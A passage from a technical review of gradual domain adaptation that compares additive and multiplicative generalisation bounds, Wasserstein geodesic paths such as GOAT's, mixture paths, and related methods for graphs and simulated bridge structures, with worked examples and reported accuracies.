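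Removing an intermediate domain between a fixed source and target may raise the step size Δ, but it cannot raise the path length TΔ, and it lowers the sampling term T/√n. Leaving aside the pooled term, the additive bound therefore gets tighter with fewer domains. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) argues that when few intermediate domains are available, the distance between neighbours becomes large and the bound becomes loose, which seems to confuse Δ with TΔ.

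### What the hidden constants could change

If the path length is fixed, TΔ no longer depends on the number of steps, and only the sampling terms matter. For n = 2,000 they are:

| Steps, T | T/√n | 1/√(nT) | Total | Total with the pooled term multiplied by 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.008 | 0.187 | 0.53 |
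| 10 | 0.224 | 0.007 | 0.231 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.447 | 0.005 | 0.452 | 0.67 |

With constants of one, the total rises from the start. The last column shows how a different constant can create an optimum at eight steps. More generally, if the sampling terms are aT/√n and c/√(nT), the minimum is at

T = (c / 2a)^(2/3)

Two steps are better than one only if c is more than 3.4 times a, and eight steps are best only if c is about 45 times a. The theorem does not determine the ratio of c to a. The sample size n cancels out, so for a fixed path the best number of steps would be the same with a hundred examples per domain as with a million.

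The logarithms can have an even larger effect. For a neural network with k layers, the full theorem includes the term

√( (ln nT)^(3k−2) / (nT) )

For a three-layer network, the power is 7. With n = 2,000 and T = 1, the logarithm is 7.6 and the term is about 27, compared with 0.022 for the pooled term without logarithms. The larger term falls slowly as T grows. If this term and T/√n both have constants of one, the bound is smallest at about 130 steps, where it is about 16. If the loss is the ramp loss, it can't exceed 1.

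The same theorem can give one step, eight steps or 130, depending on factors that the O and Õ notation leaves out. The notation describes how a bound grows when n or T is very large, so it cannot identify a particular small number of steps, such as five or ten. The version with 130 steps also gives no useful guarantee.

### The same bound without adaptation

The lemma also applies directly from source to target. If the user keeps the source classifier h_0 and does no self-training at all, then

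target loss of h_0 ≤ source loss + C·L

The additive bound for gradual self-training starts with the same source loss as the bound for leaving the classifier unchanged, then adds at least C·TΔ and sampling terms. Since TΔ is never less than L, the bound for gradual self-training is never the lower of the two, for any path, T or n. The two bounds can be equal only when the path is as short as possible, the data are unlimited and the extra terms from online learning are left out.

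The additive bound therefore cannot show that adaptation helps. The bound for the unadapted classifier is at least that classifier's actual loss on the target, so the bound for gradual self-training must be at least that large as well. On the yearbook photographs, the unadapted classifier misclassified 24.7% of the target. With any loss at least as large as the error, such as the ramp loss, the additive bound for gradual self-training must be at least 24.7%, while the measured error of gradual self-training was 16.2%. Better constants or more data would not close this gap.

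In the two-point example, gradual self-training gets everything right and the unadapted classifier gets everything wrong. Yet with unlimited data the stacked bound is C · 4/3 for both, because the path length equals the direct distance.

No published paper appears to make this objection, although it takes only one application of the lemma. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, write that intermediate domains substantially improve generalisation bounds over direct adaptation. That cannot be true of the additive bound if the comparison includes the bound's own one-step case, because with the path length fixed and the constants set to one, the one-step bound is the lowest in the table above. Chen and colleagues derive a similar sum of source error, path cost and statistical error, but say they are not trying to show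 that gradual adaptation is better than direct adaptation.

*Pave Your Own Path* (2025), which applies gradual adaptation to graph data, comes close to the objection in its mathematics. Its bound has a separate term for changes to the model. If no round changes the model's predictions on the new domain by more than δ, the target error is at most

source error + C_f·δ·T + C · (sum of the distances between consecutive domains, each raised to a power q)

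where C_f and C are constants. On any given path, this is smallest when δ is zero, which means that the model never changes. Adaptation appears in the bound only as a cost.

A bound could justify adaptation only if its assumptions gave self-training a way to reduce errors, such as the restored margin in the two-point example or the clusters in the Gaussian results. The additive analysis assumes neither a margin nor clusters, and its stability result only limits how much the loss can change.

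### The case for the additive bound

He et al. defend the additive bound mainly as an exponential improvement on the multiplicative one, and Saberi et al. also call it significantly better.

The additive bound has much smaller sampling terms. On a five-step path, the multiplicative bound required about 26 million examples per domain. The corresponding additive term is T√(ln(1/δ)/n), and if its constant is one, about 300 examples per domain are enough to keep sampling error within the same limit. The source loss also enters the additive bound only once, instead of growing at every step.

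The additive result also covers more situations because it needs neither the margin limit nor W_∞. Wang and colleagues suggest using the lemma and the stability result for other problems involving distribution shift, such as transfer learning and fairness between groups.

The stability result is useful in its own right to someone who has already decided to update a classifier regularly, because it limits the harm that updating can do. Where its assumptions hold, a round of self-training adds little more than sampling error to the loss that the shift alone could cause. With unlimited data and a shortest path, the stacked bound for the updated classifier is no worse than the one for the original.

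The bound also gives a reason to minimise path length, which led He and colleagues to generate intermediate domains along Wasserstein geodesics. Both papers report experiments in which an intermediate number of steps did best. Those results are evidence that an optimum exists in practice, but the trade-off in the formula cannot be the cause, since the stacked bound is lower and has no such trade-off.

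### Dividing a fixed amount of data

So far n has stayed the same as T changed, which means that every extra step comes with n new examples. A user with a fixed total of N unlabelled examples has to divide them among the steps. With equal shares, n = N/T, and the sampling terms become

T/√n = T^(3/2)/√N and 1/√(nT) = 1/√N

The pooled term, which was the only part of the bound that fell as steps were added, no longer depends on T. Its logarithms are also constant, because nT always equals N. On a path of fixed length, the bound therefore rises with every step whatever the hidden constants are, even at the ratio of 45 that previously gave an optimum at eight steps.

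The yearbook experiment used eight groups of 2,000 unlabelled photographs, including the target, so N = 16,000. If a user could collect that many examples at any points along the path, the accumulated sampling term would be:

| Steps, T | Examples per step, n | T^(3/2)/√N | Total examples needed to keep the term at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 0.008 | 100 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 0.022 | 800 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.063 | 6,400 |
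| 8 | 2,000 | 0.179 | 51,200 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 0.506 | 409,600 |

Doubling the number of steps multiplies the term by about 2.8. Keeping it constant would require eight times as much data in total, because there are twice as many steps and each needs four times as many examples. Real collections are less flexible, because the target photographs are limited to the target years and merging two windows produces a domain that covers a wider range of dates.

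More steps can still be worthwhile if the harm from a shift grows faster than its length. Suppose, for illustration, that a step of size s adds ks² to the loss for some constant k. On a path of length L, T equal steps then add kL²/T in total, which falls as T grows. If one direct step would add 0.5 and N is 16,000, this added loss plus the sampling term is about 0.51 with one step, 0.19 with four or five, and 0.24 with eight. Quadrupling the data raises the best number of steps only to about six. The additive lemma excludes this gain because the loss it adds for a shift is proportional to distance.

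## Shortest paths between two distributions

The additive bound includes the path length TΔ, so it is lower for a shorter path. Wang and colleagues concluded that anyone who can construct intermediate domains should keep them as close as possible to a Wasserstein geodesic, a shortest path from source to target. They left the construction to later work, which He and colleagues carried out.

### From a matching to a path

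The construction starts from a transport plan π, also called a coupling. A plan can split the mass at one location among several destinations (Santambrogio, 2010, *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory*), and it must do so when, for example, the source has two equally weighted points and the target has three. An optimal plan, or optimal matching, has the lowest total cost.

To turn a plan into a path, let every bit of mass travel in a straight line at constant speed. After a fraction s of the journey, the mass going from x to y is at

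(1 − s)·x + s·y

The domain at fraction s is the distribution of all these positions, each weighted by π(x, y) from the plan. It equals the source at s = 0 and the target at s = 1. This path is usually called displacement interpolation (*Statistical optimal transport*, 2024).

The four points used earlier to compare distances start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and end at 1, 2, 3 and 8. When matched in order, they are at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5 halfway along the path. Each point has moved half of its total distance, so the W_2 distance from the source is about 1.32, half of the full 2.65.

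Straight lines alone don't make a path shortest, because the matching must also be optimal. Suppose the source has two points in the plane, at (0, 0) and (0, 3), and the target has two at (4, 0) and (4, 3):

| Matching | Length of each move | Halfway points | Path length in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across (optimal) | 4 | (2, 0) and (2, 3) | 4 |
| Crossed | 5 | both at (2, 1.5) | 5 |

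With the crossed matching the two points meet halfway, and the path is a quarter longer than it needs to be.

For real datasets, He and colleagues find the optimal plan by linear programming. With m source examples and n target examples, the plan is a table of m × n weights, of which at most m + n − 1 need to be non-zero. Their method, GOAT (Generative Gradual Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport), creates one example in every intermediate domain for each non-zero weight. In domain t, the example made from source example x and target example y is at

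((T − t)/T)·x + (t/T)·y

Gradual self-training then runs on these domains just as it would on collected ones. Solving the linear program exactly takes on the order of n³ log n time when both datasets have n examples, so for large datasets the method solves an approximate version in roughly n² time. Because the target has no labels, the matching uses only the inputs, or features that a neural network computes from them, and may pair examples of different classes.

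He and colleagues tested how much the matching matters on images of handwritten digits, with the target rotated by 45 degrees and two intermediate domains given. The optimal matching did almost as well as an oracle that paired each image with its own rotated copy. Pairing images at random gave no real improvement over using the given domains alone. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of path length, because about nine in ten random pairs join different digits, so random pairing also produces examples that belong to no clear class.

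### Why no path can be shorter

The lower limit on path length follows from the triangle inequality. Take one intermediate domain μ_1 between μ_0 and μ_2. Moving the mass by the best plan from μ_0 to μ_1, and then by the best plan from μ_1 to μ_2, is one way to get from μ_0 to μ_2. No bit of mass ends up farther from its start than the sum of its two moves. Averaging over all the mass, with any exponent p, gives a cost of at most W_p(μ_0, μ_1) + W_p(μ_1, μ_2). The best direct plan costs no more than this, so

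W_p(μ_0, μ_2) ≤ W_p(μ_0, μ_1) + W_p(μ_1, μ_2)

Adding the other domains one at a time gives TΔ ≥ L for any path.

The straight-line path reaches this limit. Between fractions s and s′ of the path, each bit of mass moves a share s′ − s of its total distance. This movement is a transport plan with cost (s′ − s)·L, so the distance between the domains at s and s′ is at most (s′ − s)·L. The shares add up to 1 over the whole path, so its length is at most L, and since it cannot be less than L, it equals L. The same argument appears in *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2017), a study of how different distances shape the space of distributions.

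He and colleagues combine the two halves in their Proposition 2, which states that TΔ is at least L, with equality if and only if the intermediate domains lie in order along the Wasserstein geodesic. They justify the "if" in a sentence but do not argue the "only if", which can be proved by connecting each domain to the next with a geodesic. This gives a continuous path of length TΔ. If TΔ = L, no path is shorter, so the whole path is a geodesic.

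The proposition is their reason for generating domains along geodesics. They treat TΔ as the dominant term of the additive bound, and a geodesic minimizes it. They refer to "the" geodesic and construct the straight-line one, but the proposition covers every p ≥ 1. For p > 1, Santambrogio states that every constant-speed geodesic comes from an optimal plan through this straight-line construction. For p = 1, there are many other constant-speed geodesics.

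### The mixture path

A mixture path replaces a growing share of source examples with target examples, without moving any example through the space between. Suppose all the source mass is at 0 and all the target mass is at 6. The straight-line path in nine steps moves all the mass by 2/3 at each step. Each step therefore has size 2/3 under W_p for any p, and the path length is 6.

On the mixture path in nine steps, one ninth of the mass jumps from 0 to 6 at each step and the rest stays where it is. Then:

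- W_1 = (1/9) · 6 = 2/3 per step, and the path length is 6
- W_2 = √((1/9) · 36) = 2 per step, and the path length is 18
- W_∞ = 6 per step, and the path length is 54

More generally, the mixture path has length 6 · T^(1 − 1/p):

| Steps, T | Straight-line path, any p | Mixture path, W_1 | Mixture path, W_2 | Mixture path, W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
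| 100 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 600 |

Under W_1, moving a ninth of the mass the whole way counts as the same distance as moving all of it a ninth of the way, so the two paths are equally long. More generally, *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* proves that the mixture path is a shortest path under W_1 between any two distributions a finite distance apart. Many hybrids of the two paths are also shortest, including paths that spread each bit of mass along the line to its destination. W_2 gives disproportionately more weight to longer moves, so the length of the mixture path grows without limit as the steps get finer.

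Even two straight-line paths can be equally long for one p and not for another. The alternative plan for the four points moves only the point at 0, so halfway along the points are at 1, 2, 3 and 4. In two steps, this path has a W_1 length of 2, the same as matching in order, but its W_2 length is 3, compared with 2.65 for matching in order.

This weakens the case for geodesics that He and colleagues make. The additive bound is tightest with W_1, where it has the same value for the mixture path and the straight-line path. With W_2 the bound is higher for the mixture path, but only because replacing W_1 with W_2 loosens the bound more for that path, so the higher value is not evidence that self-training does worse there.

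The margin gives a reason to prefer gradual movement. The bound by Kumar and colleagues requires every step to be shorter than the margin, 1/R, under W_∞. The straight-line path from 0 to 6 meets this condition if it has enough steps. Each step of the mixture path has size 6 regardless of the number of steps, so adding steps does not help if 6 is more than the margin.

In their two-point example, the straight-line path and the mixture path both have W_1 length 4/3. The intermediate domain that lets gradual self-training succeed is halfway along the straight-line path. On the mixture path, every example added is already on the wrong side of the boundary, so the source classifier mislabels it. While these examples are less than half of the data, the source classifier still has the lowest possible training loss, and self-training leaves it unchanged. Once they are the majority, self-training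 fits their wrong labels more closely. The final classifier gets every target example wrong, regardless of the number of steps.

### An experiment with mixed-in target images

Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The source images were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and the target images by 55 to 60 degrees. In the main experiment, the rotation increased steadily from 5 to 60 degrees across 42,000 intermediate images, divided into windows of 2,000 that each covered about 2.6 degrees. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the classifier could not track an individual digit as it turned.

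For the mixing experiment, they kept the source and target but removed the intermediate angles. They built 20 domains in which a share i/20 of the images in domain i had target angles and the rest had source angles. The first domain was thus 5% target images and the last was entirely target images. The results are averages over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| Source classifier, no adaptation | 31.9 ± 1.7% |
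| Direct self-training on the target | 33.0 ± 2.2% |
| Gradual self-training, target images mixed in | 33.5 ± 1.5% |
| Gradual self-training, images rotated steadily | 87.9 ± 1.2% |

Mixing in target images gave no measurable benefit over direct self-training, probably because the source classifier mislabels about two-thirds of the target images. Most of the images added at each step therefore get wrong pseudo-labels, and there are no images at intermediate angles from which the classifier could learn better ones.

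Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to a large Wasserstein distance between successive domains, since images turn by about 55 degrees. The distance is large under W_∞, which their theory uses, but not under W_1, because only a twentieth of the images change at each step and each step is exactly a twentieth of the source-target distance. The mixture path has the least possible W_1 length, and the steady rotation is almost certainly longer, since the pixel values of a turning image do not change in a straight line. The rotation path therefore had no advantage in W_1 length, though it reached 87.9% accuracy and the mixture path reached only 33.5%.

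This result comes from only one dataset and one mixing schedule, and the paper does not give the number of images in each mixed domain. But the 54-point difference is far larger than the variation between runs, and it supports moving examples gradually, as the margin theory recommends. The successful path was not a straight-line geodesic, so the result does not show that such geodesics work well.

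### Whether the steps should be equal

He and colleagues also recommend spacing the domains uniformly along the geodesic, and their construction places domain t at a fraction t/T of the way along it. Path length gives no reason to prefer equal spacing. On a straight path from 0 to 6, stops at 2 and 4 give steps of 2, 2 and 2, while stops at 1 and 5 give steps of 1, 4 and 1. Both sets of steps add up to 6 and have the same average, so the additive bound is the same. Wang and colleagues, whose bound uses only the average step, recommend staying near the geodesic but don't argue for equal spacing.

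The multiplicative bound does favour equal steps. A step of x margins multiplies the loss by 2/(1 − x). If two steps have sizes a + d and a − d, their denominators multiply to

(1 − a − d)(1 − a + d) = (1 − a)² − d²

This is largest when d = 0, so making two unequal steps equal always lowers the combined multiplier. For a fixed number of steps and a fixed path length, the product is therefore smallest when all the steps are equal. The same result follows from the convexity of −ln(1 − x), the part of each factor's logarithm that depends on the step size.

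For a path three margins long in five steps, the multiplier on the starting loss is:

| Step sizes in margins | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 3,125 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | about 3,600 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | about 14,800 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | not allowed |

Slight unevenness costs little, but a single step close to the margin is expensive.

Even here, equal steps minimize only the contribution of the starting loss. Each step also adds the lowest achievable loss, α*, and a sampling error. Later steps multiply these additions, while the first step multiplies only the starting loss, so the first step can be a little longer. If α* equals the starting loss and data are unlimited, the best first step on this path is about 0.66 margins and the others are just under 0.6. This improves on equal steps by only a little over 1%.

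The full proof of the additive bound contains one quantity that depends on spacing. This is the discrepancy, which the proof limits by the average distance from the domains to the target. For domain τ, He and colleagues write that distance as (T − τ)Δ, which assumes that the remaining steps have the average size. If the actual steps are Δ_1 to Δ_T, the average distance along a geodesic is

(1·Δ_1 + 2·Δ_2 + … + T·Δ_T) / (T + 1)

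because step i lies between the target and i of the T + 1 domains. For three steps with a total length of 6:

| Steps | Average distance to the target |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 3 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 2.25 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 3.75 |

Equal steps therefore have no advantage in the proof. If anything, its bound is lower when the long steps come first. In the extreme case, the first step covers the whole distance, which amounts to direct adaptation followed by more rounds of self-training on the target. The same average distance appears where the proof limits the final classifier's loss on the earlier domains, and there too it is smaller when the long steps come first. Neither appearance of the average is a good reason to start with a long step, because the simpler stacked bound is lower and doesn't include it.

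The table also shows a small error in the published lemma. For steps of 1, 1 and 4, the lemma's formula gives 3, but the true average distance is 3.75. The final bound still holds because the average distance can never exceed the path length, and the O notation hides the difference.

The argument for equal steps therefore depends on the harm from a shift growing faster than its length, as it does near the margin. Equal steps also minimize the longest step, which matters when one step over the limit removes the guarantee. But when some intermediate domains are given, GOAT inserts the same number of generated domains into every gap between them. Steps are then equal within each gap, but a gap twice as long has steps twice as long.

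Steps of equal length can also differ in difficulty. Suppose the classes are two round Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of the origin, and the line between their centres turns through 80 degrees from source to target. On the straight-line path, with each cloud matched to its own class, each centre moves in a straight line and is closest to the origin halfway. Four equal steps therefore turn the best decision boundary by about 17, 23, 23 and 17 degrees. To turn it by 20 degrees each time, the steps would have to cover about 28%, 22%, 22% and 28% of the path.

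## When the shortest path does not follow the real change

A Wasserstein geodesic is the shortest path between two domains, but the data may have changed along a longer one. In that case GOAT, the method that He and colleagues built on geodesics, can generate intermediate domains unlike any that the data passed through. It may match examples of different classes, and the straight lines between matched examples may pass through inputs that never occur.

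### A shortest path that swaps the classes

Suppose the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1. In the source, class +1 is at 0° and class −1 is at 180°, with half of the data at each point. The data then rotate by 120°, so in the target, class +1 is at 120° and class −1 is at 300°.

The class that starts at 0° on the unit circle moves to 120°, a straight-line distance of 1.73. The other class moves from 180° to 300°, which is only 1 away from 0° because the two points are 60° apart. Likewise, 180° is closer to 120° than to 300°. An optimal matching that uses only the inputs therefore sends each class to the other class's new position.

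Let each classifier put its boundary halfway between the two groups it last trained on. With one intermediate domain, the outcome depends on the path:

| Path | Intermediate domain | Path length | Target examples classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, matched without labels | 330° and 150°, at radius 0.87 | 1 | none |
| Real rotation, two steps of 60° | 60° and 240°, at radius 1 | 2 | all |
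| Straight lines, matched by class | 60° and 240°, at radius 0.5 | 1.73 | all |

On the shortest path, the examples that start at 0° keep the pseudo-label +1 until they reach 300°, where the true label is −1. Shorter steps don't help, because they make each generated domain more like the last, which keeps the pseudo-labels consistent but still wrong at 300°. On the real path, each 60° turn leaves both groups on the correct side of the old boundary, and self-training then turns the boundary to follow them.

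Matching without labels swaps the classes when the rotation is more than 90°. A single given domain at 60° would prevent the swap, because each half of the change would then be small enough to match correctly.

Including the labels in the distance would also prevent the swap, but the target labels are not available. With labels of +1 and −1, a swap changes the label by 2 and moves the input by 1, so its length is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. The correct match changes no labels, so its length stays at 1.73, which is now shorter than the swap.

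### The covariate-shift assumption

He and colleagues avoid the need for target labels by assuming covariate shift, which means that the inputs change in frequency but the relation between input and label stays the same. Formally, they assume that there is a feature space Z, a way of describing each input by a list of numbers, in which

P(label | features) is the same in every domain

They state that the distance between two domains, labels included, then reduces to the distance between their features alone. GOAT could therefore find the right path from unlabelled data.

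The circle is a counterexample to this reduction. During the real rotation, class +1 occupies only positions from 0° to 120°, and class −1 only positions from 180° to 300°. Each position has one fixed label, so the assumption holds at every stage. Yet the distance between source and target is 1 without labels and 1.73 with them, and the matching still swaps the classes. A sufficient assumption would also have to restrict distances, for example by requiring each class to stay much closer to its own old position than to the other class's.

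GOAT's optional filter would not catch the swap either. When GOAT solves the approximate version of the matching problem, it can use the matching to transfer source labels to the target examples and drop those that receive a mixture of classes. On the circle, each target point receives all its mass from one class, so the filter would keep both wrong labels.

### Straight lines between images

A correct matching can still produce a poor path. To a computer, an image is a list of pixel brightnesses, and a straight line between two images changes every brightness in proportion. Take an image of three pixels in a row, in which a bright dot moves from the left pixel to the right one:

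| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real movement | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Straight line between pixels | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |

Along the straight line, one dot fades out while another fades in, and no dot appears between them. Similarly, the midpoint between an upright digit and its copy rotated by 45° is two faint, overlapping digits, not one digit rotated by 22.5°.

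The real movement is also longer than the direct line when measured in pixel values, because each of its two steps has length √2, the same as the whole direct line. If the feature is the dot's position instead, the movement goes from 1 to 2 to 3, which is a straight line. The choice of features therefore determines both which changes count as straight and which examples are close enough to match.

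He et al. illustrate this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They trained it on source and target digits without using labels. When they decoded points along straight lines between codes, the images showed digits rotating, which did not happen when they interpolated directly between pixels.

### How GOAT chooses its feature space

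For its experiments on images, GOAT takes its features from the classifier's own network, which has four convolutional layers, or layers that detect local patterns, followed by three ordinary ones. The procedure is:

1. Train the network on the source labels and then by self-training on any given domains. Keep the first two convolutional layers as a fixed encoder, which turns images into features.
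2. Encode the source and target inputs.
3. Match these features and generate the intermediate domains from them, then run gradual self-training, changing only the classifier that follows the encoder.

The generated examples stay as features, so they don't need to be converted back into images. The current classifier assigns their labels rather than copying them from the source examples in the matching.

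He et al. prove that an encoder leaves the form of their error bound unchanged, apart from a factor for how much the encoder can stretch distances. That result does not determine which encoder to use, so they compared five feature spaces on rotated digits: the raw pixels and the output of each convolutional layer. They supplied two intermediate domains, and GOAT generated four more in each gap. Accuracy rose up to the second layer, which did much better than raw pixels, and fell after it.

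The fall may not be due to geometry alone. A deeper encoder leaves fewer layers for self-training to change and depends more on what the network learned from the source. This comparison ranks the layers by accuracy on the target, so a user with no target labels could not repeat it directly.

### Generated domains with nothing in between

GOAT depends most on its feature space when no intermediate domain is given, because the matching then has to span the whole distance from source to target. He and colleagues tested this on four datasets, with these accuracies on the target averaged over five runs:

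| Generated domains | Digits rotated by 45° | Colour-shifted digits | Yearbook photographs | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3 ± 0.7% | 40.5 ± 5.5% | 73.3 ± 1.3% | 63.0 ± 2.3% |
| 1 | 48.5 ± 2.2% | 54.4 ± 6.9% | 74.0 ± 1.3% | 64.2 ± 2.2% |
| 2 | 47.2 ± 1.7% | 63.2 ± 4.1% | 73.5 ± 2.2% | 65.0 ± 2.4% |
| 3 | 48.2 ± 2.7% | 75.7 ± 3.8% | 73.6 ± 2.5% | 66.2 ± 2.1% |
| 4 | 47.5 ± 2.8% | 79.1 ± 3.0% | 74.2 ± 2.5% | 66.5 ± 2.0% |

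The margins are 95% confidence intervals. The forest data describe each plot of land with 54 measurements, and the domains run from plots near water to plots far from it.

Generated domains nearly doubled accuracy on the colour-shifted digits but slightly lowered it on the rotated ones. Each target contains the same 50,000 images as the source with only the colour or the rotation changed, so the results differ because of the type of change.

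The colour shift adds 1 to the brightness of every pixel. The midpoint of the straight line from an image to its brighter copy is the same image with 0.5 added, which is what the real change would produce. The matching also correctly pairs each image with its own copy. Every possible matching has the same average displacement, which is the difference between the average source image and the average target image. That difference is 1 in every pixel, so no other matching can have a shorter average move. GOAT works with features instead of pixels, but a uniform change in brightness should stay close to a straight line after only two convolutional layers.

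Neither argument applies to a rotation. The halfway images are superimposed digits, and a digit turned by 45° may look more like another upright digit than its original. With no intermediate domains given, the encoder has also not been trained on digits at angles between 0° and 45°. He et al. suggest that the result occurs because the straight-line path does not follow the rotation.

The experiments do not show how much of the failure comes from pairing digits wrongly and how much from following a straight line between them. When two intermediate angles were given, the optimal matching did almost as well as a perfect one, which pairs every digit with its own rotated copy, but each matching then covered only 15°. Running the perfect matching over the full 45° would show how much of the failure remains when the pairing is correct.

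On the yearbook photographs, four generated domains added less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Changes in hair, clothing and photography probably don't follow straight lines in the features of a classifier trained mainly on the earliest pictures.

### Other measures of a good path

Four recent papers choose the path differently. *Pave Your Own Path* changes the distance, Chen and colleagues choose each step separately, and Huang and colleagues learn movements between given domains. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) sets the path by physical dimensions.

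| Method | What determines the path | What should keep the classes apart |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | least movement between features | the covariate-shift assumption |
| *Pave Your Own Path* | least change in node attributes and links combined | links that help to identify nodes |
| Chen and colleagues | resemblance to the target, balanced against movement from the current domain | an assumption that labels stay the same along the path |
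| Huang and colleagues | straight lines between features of neighbouring given domains | a penalty when moved source examples lose their labels |
| Dardeno and colleagues | gradual changes to a physical structure | damage that means the same thing in every structure |

*Graph data.* A graph consists of nodes, such as airports or academic papers, and the links between them. The fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance in *Pave Your Own Path* compares both. For a matching S between the nodes u of one graph and v of another, the cost is

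(1 − α) · Σ S(u, v) · M(u, v)^q + α · Σ S(u, v) · S(u′, v′) · |A(u, u′) − B(v, v′)|^q

M(u, v) is the difference between the attributes of two nodes, A and B record the links in the two graphs, and α sets the weight of the links. The distance is the lowest possible cost, raised to the power 1/q. The attributes and links of matched nodes change in proportion to progress along the path, so a link that exists only in the source has half its strength at the midpoint.

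Links can correct a bad match. If two groups of nodes exchange attributes but each keeps its own distinct pattern of links, matching on attributes alone would swap the groups, while matching on both attributes and links may not. In the circle example, matching on both would still swap two groups with identical patterns of links.

The generated path raised average accuracy over direct adaptation by 6.8 percentage points on airport networks, 3.6 on social networks, 3.4 on citation networks and 36.5 on synthetic graphs. One of the synthetic changes shifts node attributes from negative to positive values, the kind of change a straight line follows well. Direct adaptation did better in a few cases, including when there was no shift.

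The same paper derives a formula for the number of steps. With q = 2 and T equal steps along a geodesic of length L, the path term in its bound is C·L²/T, which falls as T grows, while the cost of repeated training is C_f·δ·T. The sum is smallest at

T = L · √(C / (C_f · δ))

so the best number of steps is proportional to the source-target distance. The benefit comes from assuming that a shift of size s changes the loss of any fixed model by at most C·s². But if one constant C holds for all step sizes, cutting the path into a million steps limits the total change to C·L²/1,000,000, and finer cuts bring the limit as close to zero as desired. The unadapted source model would then have the same loss on the target as on the source, and adaptation would be unnecessary. At best, the formula is a guide for a limited range of step sizes.

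*Choosing one step at a time.* The method of Chen and colleagues, called E-SUOT, does not fix a matching from source to target at the start. It chooses the next domain as

the distribution ρ that minimises W_2(ρ, current domain)² / (2η) + D(ρ, target)

The divergence D measures how much ρ differs from the target. The paper's main version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when ρ puts mass where the target has little. The number η controls the step size, because a small η penalizes movement heavily. The semi-dual form in the paper's title is a way to solve this problem from samples without first estimating the target's density.

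The resulting path moves towards the target at each step but need not be the shortest. Chen and colleagues compared it with GOAT on the same compressed features of each dataset:

| Method | Yearbook photographs | Digits rotated by 45° | Digits rotated by 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier | 71.2% | 58.4% | 36.8% |
| Direct self-training | 77.4% | 58.7% | 39.9% |
| GOAT | 74.9% | 65.0% | 37.2% |
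| E-SUOT | 86.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% |
| E-SUOT with three other choices of D | 79.8–81.2% | 59.6–60.2% | 38.2–42.4% |

GOAT gained about six points over direct self-training on digits rotated by 45° but fell below it at 60°. In GOAT's own features, its generated domains did not help at 45°. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the contrast at 45° fits the view that geodesics depend heavily on the feature space.

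E-SUOT's lead depends on how it measures resemblance. With any of the other three measures, it did worse than GOAT at 45°. It also moves examples without checking their classes, and Chen and colleagues list its assumption that labels don't change as a limitation. On the circle, both terms of its objective would favour sending each class to the nearer target point, which is the wrong one.

### Paths that use labels or physical knowledge

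Huang and colleagues start from given domains in a known order, so the data show roughly where the path goes. Their method, FlowGDA, uses flow matching, in which a network learns the direction and speed at which examples should move. Like GOAT, it uses straight lines between features, and the network learns to predict the displacement from an example in one domain to an example in the next. Training pairs examples by their place in a batch, not by an optimal matching, so it minimises a prediction error rather than the path's Wasserstein length.

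To preserve the classes, the method also moves labelled source examples towards the current domain and adds a penalty if the original source classifier then mislabels them. It retrains the encoder along the way, so the feature space can change to make the labels easier to keep. Without this penalty, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.0% on rotated digits and from 87.6% to 84.8% on the yearbook photographs. It fell by 1.6 points on colour-shifted digits and 2.8 points on forest cover.

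The penalty alone would not prevent the swap on the circle. With fixed features, the source classifier assigns +1 to the point at 300° and −1 to the point at 120°, so its labels would match the wrong destination. The given domains prevent the swap because they show that the data passed through 60°.

FlowGDA beat GOAT by 10.6 points on rotated digits and by 4.0 on the photographs. The GOAT scores in that comparison match the best scores from He and colleagues, who used several given domains and a different network, so the difference in set-up may explain part of the lead.

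Huang and colleagues also tested where to place a single intermediate domain when digits rotate from 0° to 60°. Angles near 30°, which split the real path into two roughly equal steps, gave the highest and most stable accuracy. Angles close to either end did worse, but still better than no intermediate domain.

Dardeno and colleagues generate intermediate domains by simulating physical objects. They aim to transfer a classifier that detects damage from a structure's vibrations to structures of a different design. In one case, a bridge with one central support gradually gains a second. The new support moves into position while its stiffness and mass rise from zero to those of concrete. Some of these bridges could not be built, but each has well-defined vibrations and a deck that can be classed as damaged or healthy. The simulation also provides the true labels, but the experiment withholds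 them and uses pseudo-labels instead, except for a fifth of the healthy examples in every domain, which keep their labels.

The better of two classifiers reached 46.8% accuracy with no intermediate bridges, 94.8% with two, and 100% with all sixteen. The 94.8% figure is an upper limit because Dardeno and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best of 60 random pairs of bridges.

In the second case, the source was a small aluminium model of a bridge and the target was the same model with a fuselage attached, to represent an aeroplane. Between them were 500 simulated structures, in which the fuselage grew and the middle support moved. The classifier had to distinguish a healthy structure from two kinds of damage, using one vibration sensor at a time:

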